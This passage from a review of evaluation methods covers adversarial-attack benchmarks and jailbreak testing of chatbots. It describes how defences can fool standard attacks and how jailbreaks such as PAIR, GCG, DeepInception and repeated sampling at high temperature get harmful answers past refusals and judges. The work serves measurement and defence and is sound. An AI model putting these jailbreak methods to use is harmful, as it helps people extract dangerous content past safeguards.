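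With thousands of images, one new attack will rarely have such a large effect. But ε<sub>0</sub> is always the distance of the most robust image, and an unusually robust image pushes the scores of all reasonably successful attacks towards 1. A published score should therefore come with the list of attacks used to compute it.

### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but the two parts it lists, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, add up to 650.

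The table shows the attack with the highest average optimality under each norm.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score (%) | Best on ImageNet | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | σ-zero | 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | APGD | 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD | 92.9 | DDN | 98.6 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted version | 97.6 | APGD, targeted version | 99.2 |

Members of the AttackBench team invented σ-zero and DDN, and two of them wrote AdvLib, one of the libraries whose versions of the attacks did best. This isn't evidence that the results are biased, but it makes the public code more valuable. No attack reached 100%, so combining several will usually find smaller changes than using any one of them alone.

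Scores vary widely between target models, and averaging obscures this. An ℓ0 version of PGD scored 91.0% on one CIFAR-10 model and 42.6% on another. VFGA ranked second among the ℓ0 attacks on a model with a certified defence, but on the undefended model it scored 66.9%, behind FMN at 87.5%.

Results often differed more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. APGD scored 26% in the ART library, against 90.9% for the original, because ART by default starts the attack from five random points instead of one. The extra starts use up the passes at each limit, so the search ends before it reaches the smaller limits. Without a common budget, the extra starts could have made the ART version look stronger.

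On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues report that AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97.0% under ℓ∞, while the inventors' version scored only 36.2% and 39.1%. They note that the two versions use different default loss functions. But their results table lists the two as performing similarly under ℓ2, so the ℓ2 scores, the table, or both are wrong.

One attack crashed unless every image was misclassified at its starting point, and another produced an error while processing images in batches. The team describes three such crashes but reports five programming errors.

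AttackBench ran nearly all the attacks with their default settings, so its ranking applies to the attacks as a user would find them in a library. Better settings could change the order.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

To compare defences, a benchmark has to hold the attack fixed. The standard protocol dates from 2020 and 2021. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public leaderboards that test every model on the same images, with the same perturbation limit ε and the same set of attacks. For ℓ∞, ε is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

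AutoAttack is a set of four attacks: two versions of APGD with different loss functions; FAB, which looks for small changes; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. None of them needs tuning by hand. They run one after another, each only on the images where the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Running AutoAttack on every model standardizes the attack, but the amount of computation still varies between models. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used between 183 and 6,691 passes per image under ℓ∞. AutoAttack uses fewer passes on weak models because its first attack succeeds on most of their images, leaving few for the later attacks.

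According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the first large re-evaluation with AutoAttack covered more than 50 defended models. For almost all of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. Using a common attack was a big improvement over each team choosing its own.

RobustBench doesn't admit every model. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds:

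- models whose gradients are generally zero, which leave gradient-based attacks without a direction;
- models with random components, whose answer to the same image can vary;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, which makes gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

In their experience, such features often make an attack harder to run without making the model much more robust. They accept that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them once a reliable standard test exists. They also rerun the evaluation instead of copying the number from the paper.

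A warning that robust accuracy may be too high appears when Square Attack lowers it by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information about the model and should not do better than those attacks, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. The rule comes from experience with a defence called k-winners-take-all. Its inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 starts instead of one, the figure dropped to 7.4%.

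In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks listed 98 defended models and one undefended model, with no entry from after 2024. The top model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. A 2018 network that was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from attacked images, had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leaderboard is still a useful record of tested models, but ranking first on it does not show that a model is the best available in 2026.

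### One limit or a whole curve

A ranking of defences, like a ranking of attacks, can change with ε. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models and recomputed their AutoAttack ranking at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

These figures probably overstate the practical problem. At very small limits, the models rank much as they do by ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones, they all do badly and small differences decide their order. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that changed places solely above the usual limit, so most changes in rank under that norm seem to happen below it.

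The choice of norm matters more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first under ℓ∞, the norm it was trained for, ranks 16th of 20 under ℓ2.

In place of AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues propose sets of minimum-norm attacks with a fixed number of passes. They built the sets on 17 of the models, as follows:

1. Run every attack in a pool and record the best distance so far after every ten passes.
2. Start with an empty set.
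3. Add the attack, or the extra passes for an attack already in the set, that raises average optimality most per pass.
4. Repeat until the set has used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

They then compared the sets with AutoAttack on the 13 remaining models. The table shows the number of these models on which the largest set was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the usual ε | Average advantage at the usual ε |
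|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The new sets are clearly better under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ at the usual limit, which the best-known leaderboard uses, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger and needs fewer passes. Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, the new sets have a small advantage, at about 99.6% optimality against AutoAttack's 99.2%, but the researchers had to interpolate AutoAttack's curve from ten points.

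Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a single ε by dividing the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary best defence. This score still depends on a choice of limits, because the area gives weight to every limit up to the one at which the best defence fails on its last image, including limits that allow changes that may be too large for any realistic attacker. RobustBench uses limits intended to ensure that a permitted change does not alter what the picture shows. A benchmark should publish the whole curve, even if it also prints a single score, so that users who care about a particular limit can read the result there.

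### Attacks without gradients

AttackBench covers only attacks that use gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and can't run a backward pass through it, so the natural budget is the number of queries. *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark for such attacks, treats attacks that query the target separately from transfer attacks, which prepare the image on a surrogate model. A transfer attack may need only one query to the target but a lot of computation beforehand, which a query count alone would leave out.

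The average number of calls can also mislead. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 easy images out of 100, using 100 calls on each. Attack B does the same and also succeeds on 40 hard images, using 2,000 calls on each. If the average covers only successes, A averages 100 calls and B about 944, although B is at least as good on every image. Reporting success rates at several fixed budgets avoids this problem. A single budget is not enough, since in the k-winners-take-all result the same attack looked much weaker with one start than with 30.

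### What a standard attack misses

The main objection to a fixed attack is that it always misses the same weaknesses. An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works, may succeed where the fixed one fails.

The history strongly supports the objection. As *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attack. Carlini and colleagues responded to such failures in 2019 with a checklist. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, the checklist calls for adaptive attacks, attacks of different kinds, and a check that each has run long enough to converge. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. Several recent defences had come with adaptive tests by their own inventors, so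 calling a test "adaptive" does not guarantee that it was hard.

RobustBench provides newer evidence, since it lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported for each model. In April 2026, the lowest reported accuracy was below the AutoAttack result for 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, and in 12 of these the difference was less than 0.4 percentage points. The four models with larger gaps all have an unusual component. One uses k-winners-take-all, and the other three add a component to a network that was already on the leaderboard. RobustBench has a similar case on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

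| Component and dataset | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on another network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In every row, AutoAttack shows an improvement that disappears under an attack suited to the component. MeanSparse would rank first on both datasets if AutoAttack were the only test. The lowest known figures don't prove that the components do harm, because these models may have been tested with more attacks than the networks they build on. The automatic warning marks the neural ODE entry but none of the MeanSparse entries, so it can't replace an adaptive test.

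This can happen even if nobody designs a defence specifically to beat AutoAttack. Suppose twenty new defences all have a true robust accuracy of 50%. AutoAttack measures 52% for nineteen of them and 60% for one whose structure happens to make the attack less effective. That defence goes to the top of the leaderboard, and other teams start to build on it.

The largest recent gap comes from defences with dummy classes. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* that these defences pair each real class with a dummy class. Training steers attacked pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", which the defence then reports as "cat". AutoAttack tries to push the model away from "cat", but the easiest way to do that is often to push it into "dummy cat", which leaves the final answer correct. On CIFAR-10, a leading defence of this type had a robust accuracy of 58.61%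 under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack that takes the dummy classes into account.

More computation would probably not have helped AutoAttack much, because it was optimising the wrong objective. On another model with the same type of defence, several thousand steps of AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 56.80%, while 100 steps of the adaptive attack by Yu and colleagues reduced it to 35.60%.

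The evidence on graphs is more limited. *GPromptShield* (2026) explains that many graph defences are vulnerable because they look for one property that attacks tend to disturb, such as the similarity of linked nodes. An attacker who knows this can choose changes that leave the property intact. In their re-evaluation of graph attacks, Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD both on a fixed surrogate and directly against the defended targets, and the results differed only marginally. But they deliberately left out attacks designed to get round a defence's central mechanism, so their result is little evidence of whether the defences would survive one.

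### A standard attack as a minimum test

Adaptive attacks can't simply replace the standard attack as the benchmark, because they depend on the skill and patience of whoever designs them, and two defences tested by different people have not faced the same test. If three outside teams have spent months on one defence and nobody has tried to break another, the first will probably have the lower score even if it is better. Similarly, some of the 83 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench without a lower figure may have withstood further attacks, while others may never have faced any.

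It makes sense to use both standard and adaptive attacks, in different roles. The standard attack is a minimum test that every defence must take, on the same images and at the same limits. Adaptive attacks then lower the score if they succeed on more images. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if no attack within the limit has succeeded on it, so adding an attack can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. Combining attacks works best if every team publishes its outcome for each image, because two attacks may succeed on different images and together lower the figure further than either alone.

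Scionis and colleagues use the same property to save computation. If a new defence after 4,000 passes already does worse at every ε than an older one did after 12,000, they reject it, since more passes could only lower its curve. This rejection is justified only if the older defence's curve is accurate. If that defence merely disrupts the attacks, as the dummy classes did, the test could reject the better model. Their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it can't properly test defences that hide or distort gradients. The reference model should therefore undergo adaptive tests before the comparison.

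*RGDM* (November 2026), a graph defence, follows this order. Its main results use Metattack, a standard poisoning attack, on the graph before the defence has processed it. In an appendix, the attacker knows the defence and can change the processed graph, with a budget of 25%. The defence still improved on the method it builds on, with p-values below 0.05 on every dataset. The paper limits its claim to the tested attacks at that budget, and an adaptive test can't support a broader claim.

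To make an adaptive result useful to others, researchers should report the number of passes, the number of attack designs they tried and who carried out the test. A failed attack by the defence's inventors is weaker evidence than one by outsiders, who had more reason to want the attack to succeed.

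## Attempts and judges in jailbreak tests

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but the target of a jailbreak writes free text, and a judge has to decide whether that text gives the harmful help requested. Chatbot output is also partly random, so the same request can be refused on one attempt and answered on the next. The number of attempts and the choice of judge can each change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

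### One attempt or at least one of many

Suppose an attack succeeds on a certain request with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the same attack has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in one attempt, about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392.

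Papers use ASR to mean both success on a single attempt and at least one success in *K* attempts. Either can be the right measure, depending on how many attempts a real attacker gets.

The average of *p* over all requests doesn't determine the ASR after *K* attempts. If one attack has a 1% chance of success on each of 100 requests, and another has a 10% chance on ten of them and no chance on the rest, both have a one-attempt ASR of 1%. With 100 attempts per request, the first reaches 63% and the second 10%.

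Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Averaging the formula above over that distribution gives

expected ASR after *K* attempts = 1 − B(*a*, *b* + *K*) / B(*a*, *b*)

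where B is the beta function. For large *K*, the share of requests that the attack has not yet broken shrinks roughly as *K*<sup>−*a*</sup>. From 100 samples, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

Attacks that come in several versions can also produce several success rates from the same outcomes. Here is an invented example with three templates.

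| Request | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | success | failure |
| 2 | success | failure | success |
| 3 | success | failure | failure |
| 4 | failure | success | failure |
| 5 | failure | failure | failure |

The average success rate over all 15 outcomes is 40%. The best template succeeds on 60% of the requests, and 80% of the requests succeed with at least one template. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known paper uses "Top-1" for the share of requests that succeed with at least one template, while another uses it for the best template's success rate.

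Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) that defenders need to know how much success rates vary across versions of an attack. In both attack families they tested, the most successful version failed on some requests where other versions succeeded. A developer who defends only against the version with the highest published rate would leave those requests exposed.

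### 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates against Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

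For each request, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model selected the most harmful-looking response for the judge to assess. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps, after which the target gave one response. Huang and colleagues' 89% is therefore close to the rate of at least one success in 392 responses, while GCG's 31% is the success rate for a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would nearly always count as a success with 392 responses, but rarely with one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from its 500 steps. Without such a test, the two figures don't show which attack is stronger.

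They then reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition. They took 49 responses to each of the 100 requests at every setting and added two higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

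Both results are possible because higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from practically no chance to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a small chance becomes a large one. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings had some effect there even without repeated attempts.

The same problem affects comparisons between jailbreaks and unmodified requests. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but they tried the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each unmodified request 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most of the others less than 60%.

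The gap between 83% and 88% is approximate because the two teams used different judges. The 83% may also be too high. Models tend to write garbled text at such a high temperature, and a judge that sometimes misclassifies garbled text as harmful help has 50 chances per request to make that error. Even so, a jailbreak with *K* attempts needs a baseline in which the unmodified request also gets *K* attempts, or readers can't tell how much the jailbreak added.

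### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat every success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity (the estimand), which depends on three choices: what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the claim covers, and what the attacker knows and can do. Comparing two rates is meaningful if the comparison meets two conditions.

The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means the two estimands must be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year survival rate. The comparison of 89% with 31% fails this condition, and even a perfect judge or a million requests would not make it valid.

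The second condition is measurement validity, meaning each rate must accurately measure its estimand. This depends largely on the requests and the judge, and doesn't require identical procedures. For example, a test in English and French needs one definition of harm but may need a different judge for each language.

The requests can fail the second condition by being harmless, and a high success rate on harmless requests is little evidence about a model's safety. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, models answered between 31% and 52% of them, and up to 94% in some categories. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might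 break it in seven and would not break it in two.

Differences in the difficulty of requests also weaken comparisons between kinds of harm. If the requests about one subject are mild and those about another are extreme, a model will look more vulnerable on the first subject for that reason alone. Few benchmarks try to make the requests equally difficult.

### The effect of judge errors

Let α be the true share of responses that meet the definition of success. The judge correctly flags a share of those responses (its true-positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags a share of all the others (its false-positive rate, FPR). Adding the two groups of flagged responses gives the expected success rate for single responses:

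E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores from the same judge. The judge in their example is 80% accurate on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

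The judge misses more successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B. These errors produce a 14-point gap, which readers would have no reason to doubt if a paper reported only the judge's accuracy.

In a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful help, but rarely did so with other models. The choice of judge also changed which of two models looked safer. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

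If the error rates are known, researchers can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates on a sample that people and the judge have both labelled, and reporting a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty from both that sample and the test. The correction works only if the labelled responses resemble those in the test, so comparing several attacks may require a separate labelled sample for each.

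False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of 50 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39.5%. A judge that is good enough for single responses can therefore be too unreliable for an attack that makes many attempts.

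In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models, used an automated judge to find responses that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) On a balanced selection of the labelled responses, four other judges did little better than guessing on average. For unmodified requests, one of these judges was right 45% of the time on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on responses from a larger Gemma model.

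The title overstates the problem for ordinary use. One judge had already flagged every labelled response as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. But an attack that makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first flagged response depends on the difficult cases that remained. One such attack, Best-of-N, had the highest reported success rate in one of the comparisons, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

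That correction is rough because it leaves out successes that the judge missed. It also discounts too much when an attack produces several flagged responses to a request, since any of them might be a real success. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason. Adding judges is less reliable, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

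### An attack that scored 96.0% and 2.7%

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. They used three judges:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 scoring method. It checks for a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing the response is.

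The table gives the success rate in percent over all 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
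| In-context examples | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translating requests into languages with little training data ranks first under two judges and last under the third, where it does worse than no attack. The researchers read the final responses from the model Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, so keyword matching counts them as successes.

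The model judge is not always the strictest. DeepInception, which wraps a request in fiction, scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the model judge. Judges also disagree partly because they handle multiple responses to one request differently. Keyword matching and the model judge evaluated all of them, while the classifier evaluated only the one that a separate scoring model had picked.

Nobody has checked the model judge, Qwen3-30B, against human labels in this setting, and the same model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and guided PAIR. Its scores for the persuasion attack on Vicuna look too high, because it gave the highest possible score for all 50 requests even though every response to four of them contained a refusal phrase. The 2.7% for translated requests is more credible, because the reading of Vicuna's responses supports it.

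Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, Rewriting first had five separate search streams of up to five steps each and scored 64% with the model judge, while DeepInception had one response per request and scored 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five responses and cut Rewriting to one stream of five steps. DeepInception rose to 66% and Rewriting fell to 16%.

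This follow-up changed both the number of responses and the number of streams for Rewriting, so it can't separate their effects. The formula for repeated attempts suggests that chance alone could explain much of the drop. Five independent streams that each succeed 16% of the time would together reach 1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or 58%, not far from the original 64%. For DeepInception, the formula predicts 85% from five attempts at 32%, well above the measured 66%, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others. None of these figures is precise, because they come from 50 requests with no repeated runs.

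In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a common default temperature of 0.8. The model had scored 0% with all three judges when it gave one response per request. With 100 responses per request, it scored 100% under keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the model judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the figure at about 42%.

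So a model that refuses once can still give a harmful answer on a later attempt, without any jailbreak. How often this happens is less certain. If the judge wrongly flagged just 0.7% of harmless responses, independently each time, it would report a 50% success rate after 100 attempts even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The informal reading makes it unlikely that such errors explain the whole result, but a proper check would need people to label the responses without knowing the judge's verdicts.

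### Asking the judge more than once

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response unless its temperature is zero. In *The Great Pretender* (May 2026), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit studied this with four attacks, five target models and two judges. They asked for up to ten verdicts and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful".

Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations tested. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change. There was no drop with the judge's temperature at zero, because the judge repeated its first verdict every time. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall was from 86% to 32%, for the Crescendo attack with ten verdicts.

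According to the paper's introduction, a higher judge temperature inflates the success rate for a single verdict by up to 54 points, but the results show a fall of up to 54 points. The results make more sense. If a judge flags a response with probability *v* each time, it flags the response ten times in a row with probability *v*<sup>10</sup>, which is only 35% for *v* = 0.9.

The rule of ten verdicts can therefore reject harmful responses because the judge is slightly inconsistent. A majority vote would reduce the noise without such a strong bias towards counting attacks as failures. Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more stable, but they can still be consistently wrong.

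Monteuuis and colleagues present their measure as a test of whether a jailbreak works consistently. But they attribute the whole decline over repeated verdicts to the judge's randomness, because the decline disappears at zero temperature. The decline is therefore evidence about the judge, and we can learn little from it about whether the same jailbreak would succeed if sent again.

The experiment also used only ten evaluation prompts, according to the results section, so one changed outcome moves a rate by 10 points. The appendix, however, calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. At a success rate of 50%, that gives a margin of about 1.4 points either way, while ten prompts with five seeds would give at least 13. The large effects of judge temperature probably hold with the wider margin, but many of the smaller differences may not.

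A strict rule can also raise scores if the attack uses it during its search. When the search continued until a candidate had received ten harmful verdicts in a row, final success rates under the ten-verdict rule were 12 to 30 points higher than when it stopped after one. Two papers that use different stopping rules can therefore report very different rates for the same attack, and readers can't tell why unless both papers state their rule.

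A more basic objection to requiring repeated success is that an attacker may need only one. The paper's appendix acknowledges this and contrasts the two ways of counting. For a request with *p* = 0.5 and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. The first figure matters to somebody who wants a single set of dangerous instructions, while something closer to the second matters to somebody building a product on a jailbroken model. Benchmark designers should state which attacker they have in mind and shouldn't present the lower figure as a correction of the higher one.

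### What shared jailbreak benchmarks fix

Two benchmarks from 2024 were meant to end the practice of each paper using its own requests and judge. HarmBench compares automated attacks on a test set of 400 harmful requests, with a specially trained classifier as the judge. It also fixed the length of the target's responses, because measured success rates fell as responses got longer. JailbreakBench fixed its requests, the attackers' access and the evaluation settings, used a language model as the judge, and required participants to publish their attack prompts.

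These benchmarks made results much easier to compare, but they didn't remove judge errors. Chouldechova and colleagues point to HarmBench's finding about length. Adding text to the end of a harmful response should rarely make it harmless, so the judge's errors probably depend on length. Fixing the length makes the test more uniform but doesn't show how large those errors are.

The newest large effort comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that fixes more parts of the test.

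| Part | Choice in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Requests | 264, with 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm |
| Attacks | Twelve known attacks that use a single message, with results for eleven |
| Targets | Eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads |
| Baseline | The same requests without an attack, at the same settings |
| Success | The response treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives actionable help |
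| Judge | One fixed group of models that follows a written standard |
| Aggregation | The share of responses that break the standard |

For privacy and sexual content, only the rule about actionable help applies.

The baseline is an improvement because it shows how many requests a model answers without any attack, and because it uses a standard of harm that MLCommons also applies in its ordinary safety tests. Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The second figure is an average over eleven attacks, so the share of requests for which at least one attack would succeed could be much higher.

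MLCommons doesn't publish the attack prompts, the code or the models that make up its judge, because it wants to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. This is the opposite of JailbreakBench's policy. Authorised reviewers can see the material, but most outsiders can't rerun the test. Even the benchmark's own team couldn't always reproduce the published success rates when it rebuilt attacks from papers.

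The judge is the weakest part. On responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the harmful ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Maple and colleagues report these errors and warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise. But if the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout the benchmark, the reported unsafe rate could not have been as low as 18.65%. Correcting that rate using a true positive rate of 0.836 and a false positive rate of 0.379 gives an impossible true unsafe rate of minus 42%.

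The error rates from the labelled sample therefore can't apply to the whole benchmark. That sample had 859 responses to attacks based on 15 requests, and one person labelled most of the responses. It probably contained a larger share of confusing responses than the full test, which must include many plain refusals. Nobody can correct the headline figures until MLCommons labels a random sample of the benchmark's own responses.

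MLCommons grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, which is meant to cancel part of the judge's error, but false positives don't cancel in a ratio. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 4%, the reference model's is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 5% for both models. The reported rates are about 8.1% and 5.8%, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.4. On the MLCommons scale, that changes the grade from "Poor" to "Good".

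Judge errors may also explain why three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, appeared to give fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. The models may have recognised the attacks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests. They may also have given harmful answers in a form that the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of these explanations apply. MLCommons plans a larger set of human labels and a new judge for version 1.1.

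### What zero successes can show

Some tests end with no successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Kaur (2026) uses this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to calculate how many trials a test needs. If the true rate is 1%, it takes 299 trials to bring the probability of no successes below 5%.

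If no attack succeeds on 520 requests, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the result rules out success rates above about 0.57% at the 95% confidence level. This limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a success, so ordinary benchmarks provide little evidence about very rare harms.

Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another twice as high. With 520 trials, it favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. According to Kaur, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure once the higher rate exceeds about 0.13%. This is correct, but easy to misread as meaning that the two results always favour opposite rates. At a rate of 1%, one would expect about five failures in 520 trials, so a single failure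 also favours the lower rate.

A strong attack can provide the same evidence in far fewer trials if it works much better on unsafe models than on safe ones. For example, if an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If an attack succeeds equally often against both, its failure is not evidence of safety, however high its success rate.

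All these limits depend on the number of attempts. If a model's true rate is 0.57% per attempt on every request, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 44%. In the experiment with Llama 2, none of the 50 requests succeeded with one response each, but half succeeded within 100 responses, according to the same judge. Making more attempts at the same few requests also can't replace testing more requests, since a model may refuse those few every time and still answer others.

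The judge also affects the limit, because it can miss harmful responses. If it catches only half of them, 520 unflagged responses rule out only true rates of harmful responses above about 1.15%.

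## Random seeds and how many runs to report

Training the target, training a surrogate, searching for an attack and sampling responses usually all involve chance. Sampling several responses to a request repeats only the last of these steps, so the score can still change when somebody reruns the whole experiment under the same protocol. According to *The Great Pretender*, most jailbreak papers still run a single seed and report the success rate as if it were fixed.

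### What a seed controls

A random number generator started from the same seed always produces the same sequence. Those numbers can affect an attack experiment at six points.

| Step | What depends on the seed |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Which records go into which split |
| Target training | The initial weights, the order of the data, random changes to training examples, and the units that dropout switches off |
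| Surrogate training | The same, plus which records or queries the surrogate learns from |
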